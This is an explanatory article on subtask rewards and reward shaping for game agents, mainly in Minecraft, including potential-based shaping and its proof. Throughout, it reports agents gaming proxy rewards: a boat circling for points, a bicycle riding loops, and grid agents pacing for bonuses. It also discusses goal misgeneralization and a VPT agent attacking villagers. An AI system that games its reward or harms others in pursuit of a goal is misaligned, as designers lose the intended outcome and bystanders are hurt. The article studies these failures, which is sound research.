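# Subtask rewards and unintended objectives in open-world game environments

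## What is a subtask reward, and why are game agents trained on them?

A reinforcement learning agent receives a subtask reward for completing an intermediate step of a longer task. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. Researchers use subtask rewards when the outcome they care about takes a long time to reach. The usual example is Minecraft, an open-world environment, meaning a large world with many possible activities and no fixed route to a goal. A practised player who starts with nothing needs about twenty minutes to find a diamond. Rewarding the steps along the way can help an agent learn to achieve such goals. It is less clear whether an agent trained this way will still do the task its designer had in mind, and games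 are an inexpensive way to test this.

### The iron sword

An iron sword in Minecraft takes one stick and two iron ingots, according to Fandom's Minecraft Wiki. The player makes the stick from planks and the planks from logs, and smelts the ingots from iron ore in a furnace built of cobblestone. Digging cobblestone requires a wooden pickaxe, mining iron ore requires a stone one, and making either pickaxe requires a crafting table. The order of these steps is largely fixed. *SEIHAI* (2021), which describes an agent for a Minecraft competition, points out that a player can't dig cobblestone before crafting the wooden pickaxe.

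This chain can be described in RL terms. The state is the situation at one moment, including where the player stands, which blocks are nearby, and what the inventory holds. The agent usually sees only part of the state, typically a small image and a list of items. An action is a single move, such as a step forward or a swing at a tree. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose its next action. The reward function assigns a number to what happens. For the sword, it could be 1 when an iron sword appears in the inventory and 0 at every other moment.

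Training tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards weighted down:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) set γ to 0.997 for Dreamer, an agent that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human data. Dreamer takes 20 steps per second, so a reward 50 seconds away counts for only 5% of its value, and the reward for a sword five minutes away counts for about one part in 67 million.

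### Sparse reward and credit assignment

A reward is sparse when it is zero at nearly every step. If an agent is rewarded only for making a sword and has never made one, it has received only zeros, so the learning algorithm has no basis for favoring one action over another. The agent has to make a sword by chance before it can learn to make one deliberately.

Such an accident is unlikely. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) calculated the odds for the first step, using agents that play with an ordinary mouse and keyboard. Breaking one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, with the agent already facing the tree. A policy that chooses at random whether to attack manages this once in 2⁶⁰ attempts, or about once in a billion billion. Hafner and colleagues made the controls easier. They sped up block breaking for this reason and let the agent craft an item with a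 single action, so the two projects' success rates are not directly comparable.

Even with easier controls, random play rarely gets past the early steps. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft in which each craft takes one keypress. The figures below show the percentage of episodes in which different players reached each step. DreamerV2, an earlier version of Dreamer, earned +1 the first time it unlocked each of 22 achievements in an episode, including every step listed.

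| Step | Random actions | DreamerV2 with step rewards | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 92.7 | 100 |
| Place table | 4.4 | 85.7 | 100 |
| Make wood pickaxe | 0.3 | 59.6 | 100 |
| Collect stone | 0.0 | 42.7 | 100 |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.2 | 78 |
| Place furnace | 0.0 | 1.8 | 32 |
| Collect iron | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53 |
| Make iron sword | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22 |

Random play gets no further than the point where it needs stone. Subtask rewards took DreamerV2 much further, but it did not reach iron within the budget of one million game steps. Over 50 million steps, it made iron tools on rare occasions.

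Even if the agent gets lucky and makes a sword after 6,000 actions, it still has to work out which of those actions deserve the credit. This is called the credit assignment problem. Most of the actions were wandering and jumping, but a few, such as saving two planks for the stick, mattered a great deal. In the Minecraft diamond task, the agent has to carry rewards back over many time steps, according to *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020). A reward for the stick shortens the distance because it arrives moments after the actions that produced the stick.

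Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) tested the benefit of subtask rewards fairly directly in *ARM-FM*, where they trained agents to mine a diamond in a three-dimensional world modelled on Minecraft. An agent rewarded only for the diamond made minimal progress. An agent that used the same learning algorithm but was also rewarded for intermediate steps consistently completed the whole sequence. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the rewards, because the second agent also received a description of its current subtask as an input. In the paper's separate grid-world test, rewards and descriptions together worked better than rewards alone.

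Subtask rewards also need a first step that the agent can reach. Baker and colleagues rewarded the agent for every item needed to make a diamond pickaxe, but an agent that started from random behaviour earned almost nothing because it never learned to collect logs reliably with mouse and keyboard. Their successful agents started from a policy that imitated videos of human players. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports an agent that learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play how to obtain diamonds, without interacting with the game during training.

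### Bonuses, item lists and phases

People often use "reward shaping" loosely to mean any extra reward, so the term covers at least three practices that give an agent different incentives. They differ in which rewards the agent can earn at a given moment.

One practice is to keep a final reward that defines the task and add bonuses to speed up learning. For example, MineRL, a set of Minecraft tasks for research competitions, includes a navigation task that gives the agent +100 for reaching a target. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) describes a shaped version that also rewards the agent at every tick based on the change in its distance to the target.

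Another practice rewards every item in a sequence and keeps all the rewards available throughout training. In MineRL's diamond task, the reward is 1 for a log, 2 for planks, 4 for a crafting table, 8 for a wooden pickaxe, and so on up to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for the diamond, according to the table in *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2020). Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) instead gave +1 for each of 12 items in the Dreamer preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, so the diamond was worth the same as the first log.

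It matters how a subtask reward treats repeated items. MineRL's standard diamond task rewards only the first item of each type, so the second ingot needed for an iron sword earns nothing by itself. Some MineRL tasks have a dense version that rewards every item received, so a tenth ingot would earn as much as the first. Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*, rewarded each item until the agent had as many as it needed.

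The remaining practice is to train in phases. For example, the designer first trains a network with a reward only for logs, then trains the same network with a reward only for the wooden pickaxe, and so on up the chain. Each phase rewards only its own item, not those from earlier phases. This risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Kanervisto and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate agent for each item. The reward machines that Castanver and colleagues use fall between an item list and phases. A small program tracks which stage the agent has reached, rewards it for completing that stage, and then moves on to the next, all within a single episode.

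None of this guarantees a large improvement. When Kanervisto and colleagues combined capped item rewards with one agent per item, the mean score in the diamond task rose from 3.8 to 4.5, on a scale where a log and some planks together earn 3. The best episode got two items further than before. The mean rose to 33.5 only after they replaced the learned crafting behaviour with fixed scripts.

### The case for phases, and what a reward measures

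A five-phase iron-sword curriculum for Minecraft was based on an attractive argument for phased training. If each phase rewards only its own item, the agent has no incentive to do anything else, so with the phases in the right order, it should stay on the intended task from the first log to the finished sword. Compared with an item list, phases do remove one obvious temptation to stray, since the agent can't keep collecting rewards for easy items when the hard ones are out of reach.

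A program computes the subtask reward as a stand-in for the outcome the designer wants, so researchers call it a proxy reward. For a stick, the proxy is a check that a stick has entered the inventory, while the designer presumably wants the agent to learn to turn logs into planks and planks into sticks. The two can differ even in this simple case. The randomly initialised agent of Baker and colleagues occasionally obtained sticks by breaking leaves, which requires neither logs nor planks. Their imitation-trained agents also took rare items from village chests, and an inventory check would give the same reward for an ingot from a chest as for one from a furnace. Whether that is a failure or a clever shortcut depends on what the designer wanted. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) place such unexpected solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable and concede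 that they have no objective way to tell them apart.

A high score doesn't show that an agent usually completes the task, because an agent can do very well on the milestones and almost never reach the goal the task is named after. Hafner and colleagues report that by the end of training, Dreamer's mean return was 9.1 out of roughly 12, yet it obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Researchers still measure performance on this task by summing milestone rewards, for example in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026).

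The argument for phases also has a logical gap, because having no incentive to do something else is weaker than having an incentive not to do it. An agent rewarded only for iron ore earns the same return whether it kills a villager on the way or walks past, unless the killing takes extra time or the agent loses health.

### Four departures from the intention

When a trained agent does something its designer didn't intend, at least four explanations are possible.

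A subtask reward may reinforce something other than the intended task. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent rewarded for hitting green blocks went round in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race. The typical sign of this problem is a high proxy return with a poor result on the task. A designer can sometimes spot the fault without running the agent, by working out which behaviour would earn the most reward. Fixing it requires a different reward, because further training on the old one will, if anything, make the agent better at circling.

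A loophole in the environment differs from a bad reward, because the reward may suit the environment the designer had in mind but not the one that was built. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They count this as specification gaming too, because they consider the training environment part of the task specification, and they attribute the problem to the designer's false assumptions about the simulator. Distinguishing bugs from bad rewards still helps with diagnosis, because if patching the bug stops the behaviour, the reward can stay as it is. Faults in the environment can also work against an agent that does the right thing. Hafner and colleagues had people play the game and discovered that MineRL ended an episode as soon as the diamond ore broke, often before the diamond had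 reached the inventory, so many successful episodes went unrewarded.

In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct but the agent learns to pursue something else. If iron is found only in caves in every training world, a policy that looks for iron and a policy that heads for caves earn the same return, so training returns cannot show which one the agent has learned. Somebody has to build a test where the two goals lead to different behavior, such as a world where the iron lies on an open cliff. An agent that learned to head for caves would walk past the iron into a cave. Rewriting the reward would not help, because it was already correct. Training in more varied worlds is the more natural remedy.

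Finally, the agent may have failed to learn, which from the outside can look like any of the other explanations. One agent that Baker and colleagues trained learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but never to smelt an ingot. They explain, probably correctly, that the policy it started from was so unlikely to smelt anything by chance that the reward for an ingot almost never arrived. A second agent, which had imitated more footage of the early game before its RL training began, went on to make iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, so the first agent's problem was its starting point, not the reward or the game. An observer who saw only the first agent might have concluded that it had acquired the goal of building furnaces. Demonstrations, exploration and longer training are sensible remedies for a failure to learn, but they are risky if the real problem is a faulty reward, because the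 agent may use the extra ability to exploit the fault.

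## When does an added reward change which behaviour is best?

Adding a reward to a task can speed up learning, but it can also change which policy earns the highest return. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem while training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent received a bonus for moving closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it received the bonus on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

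Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the bicycle example to a short row of positions with the goal at one end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1. A round trip then gives 1, so without discounting, an agent can collect unlimited reward by going back and forth without ever reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move away from the goal, a round trip gives −2, the same as without the added rewards.

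### The theorem of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually estimates how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's own reward plus a bonus:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Adding this bonus is called potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with the bonus if and only if it is optimal without it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds whether or not the potential is correct. A designer could therefore badly misjudge the value of a furnace without changing which policy is best.

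The other half of the theorem is that no other form of added reward carries the guarantee if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that any bonus of a different form changes which behaviour is best in at least one environment. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular game, but the designer has to show this for that game.

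### Why the bonus cancels

The proof is short enough to follow on an episode of three steps, in which the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The return discounts the second bonus by γ and the third by γ², so the three bonuses contribute:

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). What remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For an episode of T steps, the same cancellation runs as follows:

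Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)], summed from t = 0 to T − 1

= [γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + … + γᵀΦ(s_T)] − [Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]

= γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Everything the agent did between the first state and the last has dropped out.

The term for the last state still depends on the agent's behaviour, so it can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the potential is 5 when the agent holds an iron ingot, and the episode ends while it is holding one. The return then keeps a bonus of γᵀ · 5, which is larger the sooner the episode ends, so the agent may do better by dying with an ingot than by going on to make a sword. To prevent this, the potential has to be zero in every terminal state. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this rule is needed because each step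 subtracts the potential that the previous step added, and no step follows the last one to subtract its potential.

With that rule in place, the bonuses in any completed episode add up to −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the policies' ranking doesn't change. Klassen's slides derive the same result for individual actions. If Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect after taking action a in state s, shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This subtracts the same amount from every action in a state, so the best and near-best actions stay the same.

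A potential can also represent progress through subtasks. Ng and colleagues tested one in a grid world where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Their potential estimated how much of the journey was left from the number of flags already collected, so the state had to include that number. For the iron sword, the state would need a similar record of completed steps. Suppose the potential is 5 with iron ore in the inventory and 4 without it, and γ is 0.997, as in Dreamer. The agent loses 1.01 by throwing the ore away and gains 0.99 by picking it up again. If the designer instead gave a reward of 1 for every piece of ore entering the inventory, the agent could keep gaining reward by dropping and collecting the same piece.

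### Pacing back and forth in a grid world

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared the two kinds of bonus directly. They trained agents with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, in MiniGrid, a collection of small two-dimensional grid worlds. The agent had to cross a 9 × 9 map to the opposite corner through a single opening, either in a wall or in a line of lava. Stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward, and reaching the goal earned between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed. The agent saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 square of nearby cells and had no memory. There were 160 runs of three million steps each, ten for every combination of task, view and reward. They registered the conditions, measures and statistical tests of each experiment before running it, and conditions with the same task and view differed only in reward.

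One of their rewards repeats the mistake made with the bicycle. It pays the agent for any reduction in its straight-line distance to the goal and charges nothing for an increase. The distance at the start is about 8.5 cells, which they scaled to 1, so a step straight towards the goal earns 1/8.5, or about 0.118. To pace between two neighbouring cells the agent needs six actions: a step forward, two turns, a step back and two more turns. With a discount factor of 0.99, pacing forever is worth

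0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0

The task's own reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. By the same arithmetic, an agent next to the goal would earn about 1.1 by stepping in, including the bonus, and about 1.8 by pacing until the time limit, so the best policy under this reward never finishes the task.

In its potential-based form, the same distance signal gives the agent no advantage from pacing back and forth. A six-action round trip adds at most about 0.06, and even endless pacing from the start gives a total bonus of 1, the same as walking to the goal. The time limit does leave a small remainder. Müller and Kudenko would set the potential to zero at the time limit as well, whereas Khabibullaev and Dandekar computed it as usual and accepted an error of up to 4% of the largest potential.

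The runs matched the calculation. None of the 20 agents that received the progress bonus learned either task, and at the end of training they moved in loops in almost every test episode. By the time limit they had typically collected bonuses of 11.0 to 11.5 before discounting, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 for agents that received the potential-based version of the same signal.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a potential based on the shortest walkable path around walls and lava. The figures below are for the lava task with the larger view.

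| Added reward | Average success at the end | Runs that never learned, of 10 | Early training episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 0 | 28.9% |
| Straight-line progress bonus | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |

The shortest-path potential sped up learning in the lava task with both views. Its advantage over no bonus only just reached statistical significance with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and was clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to learning speed. Without a bonus, agents failed mostly because they couldn't find the opening, and 88% of the episodes that ran out of time ended on the wrong side of the lava. A shortest-path potential leads the agent through the gap, while a straight-line one may lead it up to the lava. However,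 the designer needs a map of the whole level to compute the shortest path. That is easy on a 9 × 9 grid, but in Minecraft it would mean knowing where the nearest iron is.

### The same optimum, but different learning

The timing of the bonuses explains the deaths in the table, even though the theorem guarantees that walking into lava never becomes the best choice. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's potentials are negative everywhere except in terminal states, such as lava, where the rule requires zero. An agent halfway to the goal therefore receives a bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. The totals over the whole episode are equal, because an agent that survives collects the rest of its bonus later, but an agent at the start of training has not learned that yet and responds only to the large immediate bonus for lava. With the straight-line potential,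 the early death rate was more than double that of agents without a bonus, and with the smaller view it was triple, at 58% against 19%. The death rates were an exploratory result for which Khabibullaev and Dandekar had not registered a test, but their analysis had predicted an increase.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's other surprising result remains unexplained. In the wall task with the smaller view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned and went round in loops, although all ten agents without a bonus learned. A negative potential gives an agent a small reward for each step it stands still, because γΦ − Φ is positive when Φ is negative. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out did earn more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. To test whether this small reward caused the failures, they added 1 to the potential in every non-terminal state,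 which turns the reward into a small penalty. Two of ten agents still failed. The change also nearly cancelled the reward for the final step, because an agent loses its positive potential on reaching the goal.

Müller and Kudenko found that even a perfect potential can fail if the agent's initial value estimates are unsuitable. They set the potential of each cell in a 25 × 25 grid to the true value of being there under the best policy, so that every optimal action earned exactly 0 and every other action earned less. An agent whose initial estimates for all actions were 0 quickly learned the route. With initial estimates of 1 or −1, the agent had not settled on it after 100,000 training steps. When the estimates started at −1, any poor action the agent tried soon looked better than the good ones it had not tried. Initial estimates matter because, for several common algorithms, potential-based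 shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to those estimates, as Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003). Shaping can therefore give the agent a head start, but if the potential is bad, the agent has to unlearn wrong estimates. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the environment.

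In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues avoided writing a potential by hand. They used the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant η, so the potential changes throughout training. They proved that learning still converges in small environments if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. The method improved the median score in their tests on 40 Atari games, but they picked the best of six settings for each game after seeing the results, which makes the method look better than it is. The proof doesn't explain the improvement, because the best overall η was around 2, far above the limit.

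A potential can also change within an episode. The added rewards still cancel as long as each step subtracts the same number that the previous step added, even if the designer has since revised that state's potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compared twelve families of methods that adapt rewards during training, and concluded that how the speed of adaptation relates to the stability of learning is still unresolved.

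### Milestones that pay only once

Most subtask rewards in games are not potential-based. The designer rewards an item when it first appears and never takes the reward back, or caps the number of items that count, as Baker and colleagues did in Minecraft. A cap stops the agent from circling for endless rewards, as the bicycle did, but it doesn't guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes one-time bonuses, which prevent repeated collection but can still change which course of action is preferable, from bonuses given at every step, which are worse because they can favour prolonging the episode.

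Even a reward the agent can collect only once can change which policy is best. Suppose an iron sword gives a reward of 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.997. The agent can take ingots from a village chest and finish the sword after 300 steps, or build a furnace, smelt its own ingots and finish after 400. Counting only the sword, the chest route is better, with a value of 10 × 0.997³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.1 against about 3.0 for the furnace route. Now the designer adds a reward of 2 for the first furnace, which the agent builds at step 50. This adds about 1.7 to the furnace route, making it the better choice at 4.7. If the designer wanted a sword as soon as possible, the added reward has made things worse. If the designer wanted the agent to learn smelting, the change may be welcome, but then the sword reward never expressed that goal.

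Added rewards can also make it best to leave the task unfinished. If the early milestones carry large rewards and the last step is risky, an agent may do best by collecting all the milestones and never attempting the last step.

*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) introduced a milestone reward that avoids both problems. Its agents followed written instructions in BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, doors and coloured objects. Some instructions involve simpler ones. Putting a red ball next to a blue box, for example, involves going to the red ball. One classifier detected when the agent had completed a simple instruction, and another learned during training which simple instructions were relevant to the main one. Completing a relevant simple instruction earned a bonus λ, at most once per episode.

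When the agent completed the main instruction, Mirchandani and colleagues subtracted all its bonuses from the final reward, adjusting for discounting. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.5 at step 10 followed by success at step 30 requires a deduction of 0.5 × 0.99⁻²⁰, or about 0.61, because a reward at step 30 counts for less than one at step 10. A successful episode therefore has the same return it would have had without bonuses, so the agent gains nothing by taking a longer route to collect more of them.

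Failed episodes keep their bonuses. Mirchandani and colleagues could have subtracted those too, but then every failed episode would have returned zero and the agent would have lost much of the signal that the bonuses were meant to provide. They kept failure from becoming attractive by limiting the size of the bonus:

λ < γᴴ · r / n

Here H is the maximum number of steps in an episode, r is the reward for succeeding at the last step, and n is the number of simple instructions. The bound ensures that an agent that completes all n instructions but then fails the task earns less than one that succeeds at the last step. It can be very small: in one of Mirchandani and colleagues' tasks, with 128 steps and 36 simple instructions, it is about 0.015, compared with a reward of 20 for an immediate success. They relaxed the bound using knowledge of the task, for example that a good agent needs far fewer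 than 128 steps.

The bonuses sped up learning in most of the six environments, although each method was run only three times per environment. The bonuses made no difference where the simple instructions were nearly as hard as the main task, and little where the main task had over 1.5 million possible instructions. The proof covers only situations in which the agent can still complete the task in the time left. An agent that can no longer complete the task still has an incentive to keep collecting bonuses.

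### Bonuses for novelty

Novelty bonuses reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, so the designer doesn't need to know the milestones, as they would for a milestone reward. In games with very sparse rewards, these bonuses are sometimes the only way to get learning started, but they can also change which policy is best. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) identifies two recent versions, E3B and NovelD, as not potential-based and therefore not guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

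The standard illustration is the "noisy TV", a screen showing random images that an agent can keep watching because the images never stop being new. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a precise version in which the agent can either take an action that reveals something about its world or keep a display of random labels running. It receives a bonus of 1/√(N + 1) for an observation it has already made N times. Although the bonus is meant to produce exploration, all policies that maximise it skip the informative action for every time horizon of 64 steps or more.

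Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, looked for a way to keep novelty bonuses without this side effect. They used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent rarely scores by chance. Agents with a novelty bonus do score, but they also tend to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls". Forbes and colleagues compared their method with three earlier ones that preserve the best policy.

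One earlier method subtracts all the novelty bonuses at the end of the episode, much as ELLA does after a success. Agents trained this way never scored a point. The deduction has to grow with the length of the episode to make up for discounting, and in a long game it becomes so large that it prevents further learning. In Minecraft, with Dreamer's discount factor and 20 steps per second, cancelling a bonus received five minutes earlier would take a deduction 67 million times its size. ELLA's episodes are short enough, at around a hundred steps, to avoid this problem.

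Another method takes each bonus back after a fixed delay. It worked best with a one-step delay, but still did significantly worse than the ordinary novelty bonus. The remaining method fades the bonus to zero by halfway through training, so the agent trains on the game's reward alone in the second half. Agents scored well early on, but their scores fell sharply as the bonus faded and did not recover.

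Forbes and colleagues' method, ADOPS, lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does, which the telescoping sum rules out. The agent estimates its future game score and its future novelty bonuses separately. If an action looks worse for the game score than following the current policy, ADOPS reduces the novelty bonus until the action also looks worse overall. If the action looks at least as good, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary so that novelty elsewhere can't outweigh it. ADOPS leaves bonuses unchanged when they don't affect the order of the actions.

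ADOPS is consistent with the proof by Ng and colleagues that only potential-based bonuses are safe, because that proof applies to a designer who knows nothing about the environment, whereas ADOPS uses estimates of what each action is worth there. The guarantee for ADOPS assumes that those estimates are correct, so in practice it depends on their accuracy, and they are wrong at the start of training. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a version that phases the corrections in gradually. Over 20 runs, that version scored significantly higher than the plain novelty bonus (p = 0.038), and every version of ADOPS beat the earlier methods. These results come from a single game.

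### Rewards that the theorem does not cover

All these guarantees are relative to the task's original reward, so if that reward is wrong, potential-based shaping preserves the wrong optimum. If the sword reward is the same whether or not the agent kills a villager on the way, shaping adds the same total in both cases, and a designer who objects to the killing has to change the original reward.

The theorem also does not determine which policy an agent learns when several are equally good. If looking for iron and heading for caves earn the same return in every training world, they still earn equal returns after any potential-based shaping.

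The theorem does not cover training in phases. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for a final reward that stays in place while the bonus is added. In a phase that rewards only logs, the sword reward is absent, and the best policy is whichever one gets a log soonest. If walking off a ledge gets the agent to the tree a second sooner, then walking off is better in this phase, even if the agent lands with too little health left to go mining. A designer who wants the guarantee could keep the sword reward throughout and turn the completed steps into a potential, but then each phase would no longer reward only its own item.

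## Did subtask rewards keep Minecraft agents on their tasks?

Two projects tested subtask rewards in the full game of Minecraft, with agents that play by mouse and keyboard. In 2022, OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining) rewarded an agent for every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, and the agent learned nearly the whole sequence. A much smaller project later tried to retrain VPT's models with rewards for making an iron sword, surviving and hoarding items. The sword training failed, and the project's designers suspected that the model was pursuing a goal of its own.

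Minecraft agents have since gone beyond collecting diamonds. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four general-purpose coding agents that killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in 27 hours and 14 minutes on Easy difficulty. They played by writing programs instead of pressing keys, and they had one stated objective and no subtask rewards. Item ladders are still used to score agents. *EviCraft* (2026), for example, awards 40 points for a wooden pickaxe, 130 for an iron one and 170 for a diamond one.

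### Imitation before rewards

Baker and colleagues began with imitation because an agent that starts from random behaviour almost never collects a log. They paid contractors to play and recorded every keypress and mouse movement. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer from video alone which keys a player had pressed. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the network can use the frames after each moment as well as those before it. The network identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly on recordings held back from training. Baker and colleagues then used it to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, and trained a second network on those labels to predict a player's next action from the frames so far.

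This second network, the foundation model, does roughly what people in Minecraft videos tend to do. It chops trees, hunts animals and climbs by stacking blocks under its feet. But it made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44. Baker and colleagues trained a copy further on videos with descriptions such as "new world" or "let's play episode 1". This early-game model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks as the foundation model, but showed no new skills.

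### Twenty-four points before the first diamond

In the RL stage, the agent had ten minutes in a new world to make a diamond pickaxe. Baker and colleagues chose which items to reward by working backwards from the pickaxe. It takes three diamonds and two sticks, mining diamonds takes an iron pickaxe, and so on down to logs. They also rewarded coal and torches, which human players find useful, and a few spare logs. They sorted the items into tiers and gave later tiers higher values.

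| Tier | Items and number rewarded | Reward for the full number of each item | Tier total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, 11 cobblestone, and one each of crafting table, wooden pickaxe, stone pickaxe and furnace | 1 | 8 |
| Coal | 5 coal, 16 torches | 2 | 4 |
| Iron | 3 iron ore, 3 iron ingots, 1 iron pickaxe | 4 | 12 |
| Diamond | Diamonds and diamond pickaxes, without limit | 8 for three diamonds, 8 for each pickaxe | No limit |

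Each of the first 20 planks earns 1/20 of a point, and any more earn nothing. Baker and colleagues divided the reward this way because an agent that earned a full point per plank might go on making planks and neglect the crafting table. They didn't cap the rewards for diamonds and diamond pickaxes, so that the agent would keep going after its first pickaxe.

An agent can therefore earn 24 points without finding a diamond, and collecting three diamonds and making the first diamond pickaxe adds only 16 more. The best agent, which started from the early-game model, reached a reward of about 25. The figures below show how often it obtained the last three items in an episode, next to the rates for human players who also had the goal of making a diamond pickaxe.

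| | Iron pickaxe | Diamond | Diamond pickaxe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | over 80% | almost 20% | 2.5% |
| Human players | 57% | 15% | 12% |

The agent reached the milestones more often than people did, but it crafted the diamond pickaxe much less often (2.5% against 12%). About four in five people who found a diamond went on to make the pickaxe, compared with about one in eight for the agent. The reward probably isn't the cause, since crafting the pickaxe earns as much as mining all three diamonds for it. The agent may have found its diamonds too late in the episode, found too few, or had little practice at the last step. Baker and colleagues trained each version of the agent only once, so small differences between versions mean little, but the gap between the agent and people is large.

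The agent sometimes earned rewards without doing what they were meant to encourage. Baker and colleagues rewarded it when coal or torches entered its inventory, because coal can fuel smelting and the light from torches stops enemies from appearing. But the agent rarely burned coal or placed torches, and it learned to burn its old wooden pickaxes instead. This was harmless, and rather sensible once a pickaxe had served its purpose, but the agent had learned to obtain the items without learning the uses that justified the reward. The reward table also had no penalty for harm done along the way, and *Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes situations in which a VPT agent attacks villagers.

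### How imitation kept the agent going

The reward table alone did not produce these results. Baker and colleagues also used a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy. It has the form

cost = ρ · KL(π₀, π)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the imitation policy it started from, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. The coefficient ρ began at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, which would have left it at about 0.03.

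The penalty protects skills that the agent can't use yet. The imitation policy was trained on videos that included players smelting iron, but an agent that is still learning to chop trees gets no reward for smelting and may lose the skill before it first obtains ore. When Baker and colleagues removed the penalty, the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which are worth at most 4 points together, and it stopped improving after 100,000 episodes. They had to lower the learning rate for this run because the agent did not even learn to collect logs at the usual rate. The two runs therefore also differ in learning rate, although the lower rate favoured the run without the penalty.

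When the coefficient ρ was too high, the agent could not properly improve its reward, and when it was too low, the agent forgot its skills. Baker and colleagues worked around this by starting with a high ρ and then lowering it.

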